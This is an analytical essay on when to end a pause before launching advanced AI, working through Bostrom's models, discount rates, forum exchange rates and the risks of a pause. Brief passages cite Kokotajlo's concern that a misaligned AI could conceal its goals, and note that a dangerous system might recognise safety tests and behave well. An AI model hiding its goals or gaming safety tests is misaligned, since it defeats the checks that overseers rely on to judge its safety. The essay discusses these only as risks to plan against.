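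The other reason to discount is uncertainty. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that a catastrophe will prevent a future benefit, postponing the benefit by a year lowers its expected value by 0.1%, even without any preference for the present. But the background hazard already includes this loss, so discounting separately for the same danger would also count it twice. Bostrom avoids this by modelling the risk of death separately from pure time preference.

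Uncertainty about the hazard also gives little support to a constant discount rate. Suppose humanity is equally likely to face a 1% yearly hazard forever or no hazard. The average hazard is 0.5%, and discounting at that rate for a thousand years would reduce a benefit to less than 1% of its value, even though humanity's chance of surviving that long is about 50%. The longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the hazard was zero all along, so the appropriate discount rate falls over time.

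Doubts about whether safety work done now will still matter in a thousand years reduce the expected gain from a pause, but they don't increase the cost of waiting. The discount rates economists use for public projects are not a good guide, because they partly reflect the expectation that future people will be richer and get less benefit from an extra dollar. That is a reason to discount money, but the exchange rate compares well-being.

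### Loss rates compared

A ten-year pause with a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a 2% chance of becoming permanent would have to reduce AI risk by about 2.5 percentage points. A pure time preference of 1% a year would raise the required reduction to about 11 points.

The table shows each cost separately, assuming a survival probability of 80% and a future with AI that is far better than the present. The three rows about danger are alternative estimates of the background hazard, so they should not be added together. The constant danger row includes all causes, so its estimate is too high if part of the 20% comes from AI.

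| Cost of waiting | Loss rate per year | Compared with lost galaxies | Delay worth one percentage point | Break-even reduction for ten years, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outermost galaxies | 1 in 5 billion | 1 | 60 million years | 0.00000016 |
| Danger from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage | 0.003% | 150,000 times | 400 years | 0.02 |
| A background hazard of 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 5 million times | 12 years | 0.8 |
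| A constant danger of 20% a century | 0.22% | 11 million times | 6 years | 1.8 |
| A 2% chance that a ten-year pause never ends | 0.2% | 10 million times | None, since one point is too little | 1.6 |
| Pure time preference of 1% a year | 1% | 50 million times | 15 months | 8.4 |
| Pure time preference of 3% a year | 3% | 150 million times | 5 months | 28, more than the whole risk |

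## The exchange rate for people alive today

If only people alive today count, each year of delay must reduce existential risk by between about 0.5 and 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. The figure was 0.000000016 points when the only loss from delay was distant galaxies. It is much higher here because about 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.75% of the people now alive each year, and anyone who dies before advanced AI arrives gets none of its benefits. The total view counts these deaths too, but they are a tiny loss compared with all the lives that might come later, which a person-affecting view leaves out.

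### What extinction takes from existing people

The second half of Bostrom's 2003 paper considers a person-affecting version of utilitarianism. On this view, extinction is worse if anyone alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling space.

If nobody alive in 2003 could live long enough to benefit from space colonization, sudden extinction would have cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom placed a loss of that size in the same broad class as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who held this view would consider existential risk very important, but might still do more good by working on one of those other problems.

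But he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough that would let people alive today survive that long below about 1%, because people forecast technology poorly. Extra money soon stops adding much to a person's well-being, but extra years of healthy life and greater mental powers might keep adding to it. So even a 1% chance of billions of good years could be worth more to someone than the rest of an ordinary life.

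This makes both extinction and delay worse, because extinction takes the chance away from everyone and delay takes it away from those who die in the meantime. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh safety against speed. In 2003, Bostrom offered no exchange rate between the two.

### Forty years or 1,400

The numbers come from Bostrom's 2026 paper, which considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because patients who refuse the operation will die anyway.

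He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that, with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Dividing one by that risk gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

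Suppose people must either launch now, with a probability *x* that everyone dies at once, or never launch. Launching gives a longer life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better if

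*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Bostrom calculates the highest acceptable risk for several cases:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% therefore depends mostly on the 1,400 years. It also depends on everyone getting them, which one commenter on the paper doubted. If only a tenth of people received the longer life and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to 77%.

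A risk threshold for choosing between launching now and never launching can't be used to decide between launching now and launching in five years. For example, a patient who would accept a 90% risk rather than go without surgery should still wait a month if a better surgeon is about to arrive.

### When to stop waiting

To find the best time to launch, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining AI risk each year. If the risk at time *t* is *p*(*t*), a person's expected remaining years are

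(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁.

A person's life expectancy here has two parts. The first is the time they can expect to live before AI is launched. The second is the chance that they live to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years of life that would follow. Delaying the launch makes it more likely to go well but makes the person less likely to live to see it.

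Expected years are highest when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the continuous rate of safety progress. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 18.6%, whatever it was at the start. From 20%, that takes eight months. From 50%, it takes more than nine years.

| Share of AI risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
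|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

These results are Bostrom's, except for the 31.4 years. His table lists 14.3, but a commenter reran the model and found that his formula gives 31.4.

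Long waits are best when the starting risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. If safety progress is very fast, a short wait captures most of the benefit. If it is very slow, people die before the risk falls much. With no progress at all, launching immediately is best at a starting risk of 95%, and never launching is best at 99%.

The reasoning is the same as in Binder's rule for when to launch, except that each person's own risk of death replaces the background hazard. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% safety progress, the best wait was 28 years for a background hazard of 0.1% a year. It falls to eight months for a personal risk of death of 2.5% a year.

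In the constant-progress model, people who should wait 9.4 years today should wait 8.4 years a year from now, because the target risk stays at 18.6% while the actual risk falls. The launch date therefore stays fixed. The commenter who found the misprint had worried that a generation following this model would never launch, because the people alive next year would again have 40 years left and decide to wait.

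### The price of one year

Bostrom reports waiting times, but his formula also gives an exchange rate. At a survival probability *s*, the reduction in risk that makes up for one year of delay is approximately

*s* × *m*₀ − *m*₁.

The first term is the chance of dying during the year and missing a successful launch. The second is a small correction for the year people live through while waiting. At a survival probability of 80%, the result is 0.8 × 2.5% minus 0.07%, or about 1.9 percentage points. A one-point reduction in risk therefore justifies only about six months of delay, compared with 60 million years when the only loss counted was distant galaxies.

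This exchange rate is probably too high for short delays, because Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% risk of dying each year. That produces the right average lifespan but too many deaths in the near term. Only about 0.75% of people actually die each year, or 170,000 a day, because most people are young or middle-aged. At that death rate, a year's delay must reduce existential risk by about 0.53 percentage points to be worthwhile, and a one-point reduction justifies nearly two years of delay.

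The correction also changes the waiting times. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress a year, a yearly death rate of 0.75% lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter than that, but still years long. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and in this case a simplification about when people die makes the difference between launching almost at once and waiting for much of a decade.

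Individual rates also differ widely from the average. Someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year should want a year's delay to reduce existential risk by at least 3.9 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so that person loses almost nothing from a year's delay.

With better medicine, a smaller reduction in existential risk would be enough to justify a year of delay for everyone. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, and most people could expect to live to see an AI that five decades of safety work had made much less dangerous.

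### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then changes what a year of life is worth. Here are the best waiting times when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year:

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount, life after AI twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
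| 3% discount, life after AI ten times as good | Launch now | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 3% discount, twice as good, diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At a discount rate of 3%, the later centuries of a 1,400-year life count for almost nothing. People then have less to gain from a launch, while the decades they already expect keep most of their value, so they should be more cautious about launching. But waiting also postpones any improvement in the quality of life after AI, and that delay matters more to someone who discounts the future. If the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate favours an earlier launch.

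A better life can justify haste only up to a point, because even if the reward were infinitely good, people would still want the best chance of receiving it. Bostrom's model implies that with a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, they should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%. Below that level, the chance of dying or the loss from discounting during another year outweighs the extra safety.

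The last row adds diminishing returns, so a person gains less from an extra decade after a thousand years than after thirty. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics, which makes twice as many years of good life only about 67% more valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip, but would lengthen the waits in the table by only a year or two.

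Even these more cautious people launch at a high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they launch when it reaches 20.6%. If it starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, they wait almost 32 years and then accept a 58% chance of catastrophe.

### Old and young, rich and poor

People's interests conflict because the old and the sick have the most to lose from delay. People whose lives are hard also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, should therefore favour an earlier launch than someone who counts everyone's gains equally.

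One could reply that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life, so extra years matter less to them. On that view, the young deserve more weight and the best launch date is considerably later. Bostrom suspects that people find this plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time.

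### A gamble with everyone's life

Counting only expected years treats a chance that everyone dies the same as the certainty that the same share of people die. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, and the commenter who reran his model used this to compare two options. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die so that the remaining 3% can live that long. Both give each person an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years they have now.

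The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the second gamble horrible. But anyone who cares even a little about future generations should consider the first worse, because survivors of the second could still have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing part of the population to benefit the rest might differ morally from letting a technology proceed, and that the second gamble would leave people with very unequal lives. The commenter answered that in the later models, too, the best time to launch can come while the risk is high. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, for example, it comes when the risk is still 32%.

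Habryka objected that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on extremely slim chances of immortality, and would probably have driven humanity extinct. In the simple model, people with 40 years left would need at least a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years, so an extremely slim chance wouldn't be enough. But they would accept a 5% chance, even if the other 95% was human extinction. Someone who finds that unacceptable has to care about something besides the length and quality of existing people's lives.

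### What existing people want

Bostrom's calculation includes only how long people live and how good those years are. People alive today also care about other things. Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's paper, noted that they want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view could count all of these, because they are preferences of people who already exist.

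Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world better. He said the wish for humanity to survive belonged in the analysis he had postponed. He considered the person-affecting view one possible part of a more complex ethical view, and did not endorse it as the whole of ethics.

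The reply about families applies to the choice of launch date but not to extinction. Grandparents and grandchildren may want different launch dates, but neither wants the other to die in a catastrophe. A failed launch would also kill children with most of their lives ahead of them. And if people alive today strongly want humanity to continue, extinction would frustrate that wish as well as kill them, while a few years' delay would not frustrate it.

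Habryka and Bostrom disagree about how strong the wish is. Habryka pointed to nuclear waste rules that cover hundreds of years, and expected almost any politician to consider human extinction terrible even if everyone now alive lived out a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on the present population than on protecting later ones, and often leave them large debts. Both could be right, since a person can care much less about each future generation than about their own and still care a great deal whether future generations exist.

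Several commenters also complained that the paper ignores other ways for existing people to avoid death. One was cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, waiting for AI would do existing people far less harm. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but noted that few people sign up for cryonics and that progress in longevity medicine has been slow.

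### Rates that people have proposed

People who include their own moral judgement tend to reach lower rates than a count of deaths would give. In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one commenter started from the roughly 0.7% of people who die each year. If those deaths were the only harm from delay, the commenter would accept a year's delay to reduce existential risk by as little as 0.002 percentage points. This implies that the commenter considers an existential catastrophe about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

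The same commenter's overall rate was higher, at 0.1 points a year, because it included the background hazard. During a long delay, a nuclear war or a catastrophic pandemic might disrupt society and leave less careful people in charge of building AI. The commenter put the chance of such a shock at around 1% a year and thought there was a substantial chance that it would make AI much more dangerous.

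Before learning that the 0.1-point figure included outside shocks, a second participant thought it was far too high for a society to accept. This person doubted that any government would knowingly take a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner, and guessed that society would endorse something closer to 0.01%. A third thought the common-sense figure was closer to one point than to 0.1, citing how much people spend on health care and how little they spend on preventing extinction.

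The first commenter replied that people also spend little on defeating ageing, and seem to care more about children living full lives than about old people living longer. A rate based on these priorities might start from the yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25%, and halve it to reflect the preference for children, which again gives about 0.1 points.

| Basis for the rate | Cut in risk that makes up for one year of delay, in percentage points | Delay worth one point |
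|---|---|---|
| Lost galaxies only | 0.000000016 | 60 million years |
| First commenter, deaths only | 0.002 | 500 years |
| Second commenter, what society would endorse | 0.01 | 100 years |
| First commenter, with outside shocks | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Existing people, at the actual death rate | 0.53 | 1.9 years |
| Third commenter, common sense | Nearer to 1 than to 0.1 | Nearer to 1 year than to 10 |
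| Existing people, at Bostrom's constant death rate | 1.9 | 6 months |

Spending is weak evidence for any of these figures. People may spend little on preventing extinction because they consider it unlikely or don't know how to prevent it, even if they would hate for it to happen.

### Growth against extinction

Delay also postpones benefits other than longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

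Suppose, for example, that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that consumption stays level once the planner switches the AI off. Suppose also that people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Running the AI for one year then adds a tenth of a year's consumption to every later year, while extinction would take away six times a year's consumption in each of those years. The gain justifies a risk of up to 0.1 ÷ 6, or about 1.7%, so the planner should accept the 1% risk.

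As people get richer, another 10% matters less to them compared with staying alive. The planner should stop when they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption, because 0.1 ÷ 10 is exactly the 1% risk. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which corresponds to a curvature of 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People become 55 times richer, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.
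- If the curvature is 2, so that well-being approaches a ceiling, the planner stops after four and a half years. People are 57% richer, and the total risk is about 4%.

The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on a psychological quantity that is hard to measure at levels of wealth nobody has experienced. The acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life stay valuable to people who already have all the goods they want. By Bostrom's simple formula, doubling life expectancy would justify a 50% risk even if nobody became richer.

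Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to include growth without AI and safety improvements from pausing or investment. In the example, if the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, a year of AI would add eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and would initially be worth a risk of 1.3% instead of 1.7%. If a pause halved the yearly risk in the original example to 0.5%, a planner with a curvature of 2 would run the AI for 11 years after the pause and triple people's consumption. The total risk would be about 5%, slightly higher than without the pause, because the planner would run the AI for longer.

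### Giving weight to both views

Many people care about those alive today and about future generations, without being sure how to weigh one against the other. Let *w* be the share of an existential catastrophe's badness that comes from what it does to people now alive. The loss rate is then a weighted average,

*w* × (loss rate for existing people) + (1 − *w*) × (loss rate for the long-term future).

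At the actual death rate and a survival probability of 80%, existing people lose about 0.66% of their expected benefit with each year of delay. If the long-term future loses only distant galaxies, its loss rate is one in 5 billion. These are the results for different weights:

| Share of the badness that falls on people alive today | Break-even reduction for one year, in percentage points | Delay worth one point |
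|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.53 | 1.9 years |
| Half | 0.26 | 3.8 years |
| 1% | 0.0053 | 190 years |
| One in a million | 0.00000054 | 1.8 million years |
| None | 0.000000016 | 60 million years |

Someone who splits the weight evenly between existing people and the long-term future gets almost the same answer as someone who cares only about existing people. The losses from delay fall almost entirely on people now alive, so halving their weight only halves the exchange rate. The rate reaches millions of years only if existing people get almost no weight. Deaths during the delay matter more than lost galaxies unless existing people get less than about one 33-millionth of the weight.

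The total view gives people alive today a very small share. Eight billion people living for 1,400 years would have about 10^13 years of life. A future in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years would contain 10^18 years of life, so existing people's share would be about one in 90,000. If humanity settled other galaxies, their share would be far smaller. An even split therefore requires treating existing people's interests as a separate consideration that greater numbers cannot outweigh.

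The commenter who reran Bostrom's model also calculated how long people alive today could wait if they gave up some of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% safety progress a year, a purely self-interested population would wait eight months and have a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If people gave up a tenth of that, they could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be down to about 6%. If they gave up half, they could wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's first table of waiting times.

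Even a much smaller sacrifice of life expectancy allows a much longer wait, because life expectancy changes little close to the best launch date. In the same example, giving up 1% of life expectancy, or about 11 years out of 1,120, extends the wait from eight months to almost three and a half years and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to 14%.

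## How much risk a pause can remove

The exchange rate is the risk reduction needed to justify each year of delay. How many years are justified depends on how quickly waiting makes AI safer, and on whether the later years of a pause reduce risk as much as the early ones.

### When to stop waiting

Let *p*(*t*) be the existential risk from AI if people launch it after waiting *t* years, and let *c* be the yearly loss rate. One more year of waiting lowers the risk from *p*(*t*) to *p*(*t* + 1). It also loses a fraction *c* of the future's value, but only in the futures where the launch goes well. Another year is therefore worthwhile as long as

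*p*(*t*) − *p*(*t* + 1) > *c* × (1 − *p*(*t* + 1)).

A pause should end when the risk reduction from another year falls to about the yearly loss from delay times the probability of survival. Binder's rule is the case where the background hazard is the only loss.

This test applies to the next year of delay, not to the pause as a whole. If the early years remove most of the risk, a long pause can show a net gain per year on average even though its last years lose more than they gain.

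Suppose the risk is 20% today and halves every five years, and each year of delay reduces the value of launching by 0.7%, roughly the share of people now alive who die each year. The last column gives the expected value of each choice, on a scale where a perfectly safe launch today scores 100.

| Length of pause | Risk at launch | Average reduction per year, in points | Reduction in the last year, in points | Expected value |
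|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – | – | 80.0 |
| 1 year | 17.4% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 82.0 |
| 5 years | 10% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 86.9 |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.5 | 0.74 | 88.6 |
| 20 years | 1.25% | 0.94 | 0.19 | 85.8 |
| 30 years | 0.3% | 0.66 | 0.05 | 80.8 |

The tenth year of delay removes 0.74 points of risk, more than the 0.67 needed to justify it. The eleventh removes 0.65 points, but about 0.67 is still needed, so the best time to launch is after about ten years.

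In this example, a 20-year pause removes an average of 0.94 points of risk a year, which is more than enough to justify the delay, so it is clearly better than no pause. But its second decade removes only 3.75 points, and would have to remove between six and seven to be worthwhile. Any pause shorter than about 31 years is better than launching immediately, so showing that a pause is better than no pause doesn't show that it is the right length.

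### Why the exchange rate has so little effect

When risk falls by a constant proportion each year, the rule has a simple solution. If *k* is the continuous rate of decline, people should launch when the risk reaches

*c* / (*k* + *c*).

For a risk that halves every five years, *k* is about 0.139. These are the results for the main costs discussed so far:

| Yearly cost of delay | Best wait | Risk at launch |
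|---|---|---|
| One in 5 billion (distant galaxies only) | 135 years | 1.4 in a billion |
| 0.1% (an illustrative background hazard) | 24 years | 0.7% |
| 0.7% (deaths of people now alive) | 10 years | 4.8% |
| 2.5% (the death rate in Bostrom's model) | 2 years | 15% |

The yearly loss from delay is 35 million times larger in the third row than in the first, but the best wait is only 13 times shorter, because each halving of the risk takes five years however small the risk already is. If the yearly loss is ten times smaller, people should wait until the risk is about ten times lower, which takes just under 17 more years. A factor of 35 million is about seven and a half factors of ten, so the two best waits differ by about 125 years.

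Most of the extra waiting also removes very little risk. The first 24 years remove more than 19 percentage points and bring the risk down to 0.7%, so the next 111 years can remove at most 0.7 points.

The starting risk matters in a similar way. Starting at 50% instead of 20% adds less than seven years to each wait in the table. The forum post *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that pausing may be right even if the risk of ruin is only 5%. If that risk halves every five years, the best wait is 14 years when each year of delay loses 0.1% of the future's expected value, but only about three months when it loses 0.7%.

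All of this assumes that the risk keeps halving. Other curves, also starting at 20%, give different waits:

| How the risk falls | Galaxies only | 0.1% a year | 0.7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every five years | 135 years | 24 years | 10 years |
| Same, but 5 of the 20 points never go away | 134 years | 22 years | 9 years |
| Falls by one point a year until it reaches zero | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
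| Falls to a half after 5 years, a third after 10, a quarter after 15 | 71,000 years | 27 years | 7 years |

If safety work finishes on a known date, the best wait is the same at every exchange rate in this range. If progress slows but never stops, the best wait varies almost ten-thousandfold over the same range. The curves differ mainly in the distant future, which nobody can forecast. At exchange rates of 0.1% and 0.7% a year, they all give a best wait of between 7 and 27 years.

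The second row also shows that a danger that waiting cannot remove slightly shortens the wait at all three costs, so it is no reason to wait longer.

The rule can fail if progress starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose the risk stays at 20% for six years while researchers build the tools they need, then falls to 5% over the next four. The first year removes no risk, so people who applied the rule one year at a time would launch immediately. But the full ten-year pause removes 15 percentage points, and at 0.7% a year it needs to remove only about six to break even. With a curve like this, people have to compare whole pauses instead of single years.

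### Bostrom's phased model

Bostrom doubts that safety work proceeds at a steady rate. Before advanced AI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the system, they can run it under restrictions, probe how it fails and use it to speed up their own work. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easy problems.

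In his model, safety work removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year until the system exists. The yearly rate then rises to 70% for 3.6 months, falls to 25% for the following year, returns to 5% or 10% for the next five years, and is 2% from then on.

If the risk is 20% when the system becomes available, it falls to about 14% in the first 3.6 months and to 10.5% a year later. Five more years at the 5% rate lower it to only 8.1%. The risk therefore falls by about 20 percentage points per year at first, then 3.5, then 0.5, and finally less than 0.2.

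Bostrom calculates the best pause for people alive today, assuming a 3% discount rate, life after AI that is twice as good, and moderate diminishing returns to extra years. These results use the slower 5% rate. The starting risk is today's risk, before any of the safety work.

| When the system becomes available | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
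| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur because progress slows down at those points. A year of delay may stop being worthwhile right after one of them.

The best pause length also changes if the world becomes more or less dangerous during the wait. Systems close to advanced AI might help people make biological weapons or raise the stakes between rival countries. If the death rate doubled once the system was available, the best pause in the first row at a 20% starting risk would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medicine instead cut the death rate to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause at a 50% starting risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

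### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom also models a case where people can choose how quickly to build the system. If it would otherwise take ten years, with a starting risk of 20% and 5% progress, the best plan is to have the system immediately, study it for 1.3 years and then launch. His practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards advanced AI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it widely. He adds that the models alone do not justify any particular policy.

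Suppose people instead took the full ten years and then paused for the recommended 3.6 months. They would launch at a risk of about 8.3%, compared with 10.5% on the fast plan. The fast plan therefore adds about two points of risk but allows them to launch nine years sooner. If a year of delay must reduce risk by 0.7% to be worthwhile, nine years must reduce it by more than five points, so the fast plan is better. If the requirement is only 0.1% a year, nine years must reduce risk by less than one point, so the slower plan is better.

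The advice to keep the final pause short also depends on how much value is lost with each year of delay. Suppose the system is available now and carries a 20% risk. If the loss is 0.7% a year, the stopping rule gives a pause of 1.3 years, the same as Bostrom's. At 0.1% the pause is about 33 years, and if only distant galaxies count, it is about 800 years. On the total view, the burst of early progress is a good reason to pause at that stage, but not a good reason to end the pause when the burst is over.

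The fast route also depends on the pause happening. In the ten-year example, launching immediately without the pause would carry a 20% risk, compared with 12% for the slow route without a pause. Bostrom thinks the length of the final pause may be easier to control than the system's arrival date, which depends largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment. But he also notes that in 2026 it was unclear which company was ahead, and that any lead was a matter of months.

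The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is much less hopeful about what a few months could achieve. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argues that the most dangerous failures may be hidden, because a capable AI with the wrong goals could conceal those goals until it no longer needed to. Having the system in the laboratory would therefore not reveal every problem. He also expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart training with a different design, and these halts would add up.

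Kokotajlo thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people. In that case, progress would start slowly and accelerate once those AI researchers existed, so judging a pause by its first year would give the wrong answer.

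### Letting safety tests decide

A pause can also show how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models this by supposing that the risk is unknown when the system first becomes available, and is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

The average risk is 50% at the start and 40% by the time of the first test, about two months later. If the system passes, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 24%. If it fails, the estimate rises to 64%. Such a test can help distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but it is little help in determining whether the risk is 10% or 20%.

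The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and to continue working if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. If the system is available now and progress in the middle period is 5%, the expected wait ranges from 1.4 years for the safest type of system to 8.9 years for the most dangerous.

In that scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With 10% progress, however, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people launch earlier when a system looks safe. They are still better off on balance because the launch comes about two years sooner. The largest fall in risk in any of Bostrom's eight scenarios is 3.6 percentage points.

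These results assume that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. If a dangerous system could recognise the test and behave well, passing would be much weaker evidence of safety. If every system passed, the estimate after the first test would stay at 40%. Bostrom points out that tests are also useless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the result.

### How a pause can raise the risk

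So far we have assumed that the risk only falls with time. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and several would make the eventual launch more dangerous.

A pause could drive AI development underground, or towards less careful companies and less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move development into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. Under an international agreement, some countries might cheat, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict.

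If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, the jump in AI capabilities at its end would also leave society no chance to adapt to the intermediate systems. Kokotajlo estimates that if an agreement to slow down collapsed, companies might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. To prevent this, he proposes that if the agreement breaks down, countries destroy the data centres built since it was made.

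Other dangers are political. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. If campaigners call for a pause that never happens, and no catastrophe follows, later warnings may lose credibility. Badly designed rules could replace real safety work with paperwork. A campaign could also polarise opinion, or lead AI companies to become defensive and sideline the researchers who worry about risk. It might intensify international competition by drawing attention to how important the technology is. Bostrom also includes economic recession, because people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what there is.

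One could reply that much of this describes failed pauses. A pause that also covered chips and algorithms would not end in a sudden jump, and development would not move elsewhere if nobody could cheat. Some of the political damage may happen anyway, since AI companies oppose restrictions whether or not anyone campaigns for a pause. Bostrom himself says that even an unsuccessful campaign could increase funding for safety research.

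This is a fair defence of an ideal pause, but people who push for a pause cannot be sure of getting an ideal one, so they have to average over the pauses that might result. Suppose a five-year pause removes ten percentage points of risk if it works and adds five if it goes wrong. If each year of delay loses 0.7% of the future's value, the pause must remove about 2.9 points on average, so it has to work at least 53% of the time. If delay loses only distant galaxies, the pause has to work about one time in three.

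The kind of pause affects these odds. A leading company that pauses by itself avoids most of the problems on Bostrom's list, whereas a government moratorium carries more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international agreement could avoid some of the militarisation, but only if countries could verify each other's compliance.

Timing also matters. One commenter on *AI pause can be the best course of action* would wait to support a pause movement until there was a significant chance of imminent danger, even if the risk of doom were 5%. The post's author agreed that timing was important.

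### What people expect a pause to achieve

Estimates of how much risk a pause would remove range from almost nothing to tens of percentage points. They are all personal judgements, because nobody can compare a world that paused with one that did not.

The LessWrong commenter who proposed an exchange rate of 0.1 percentage points a year expected a well-timed five-year pause to cut the risk by about half, because it would massively increase the total amount of safety work. Søren Elverlin estimated, without giving a detailed argument, that five years would cut the risk by ten percentage points, which is also half if the risk starts at 20%. Greg Colbourn expected at least as large a reduction, and saw five years as just a start because he thought governments should end a pause only once certain conditions were met.

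Another LessWrong user guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of advanced AI would provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause and improve the chance of success by at least ten percentage points. In the example where risk halves every five years, the first year provides only 17% of the ten-year benefit. In Bostrom's phased model, it provides about 69% if the pause starts when the system becomes available. The guess therefore fits a large early burst of safety progress much better than a steady decline in risk.

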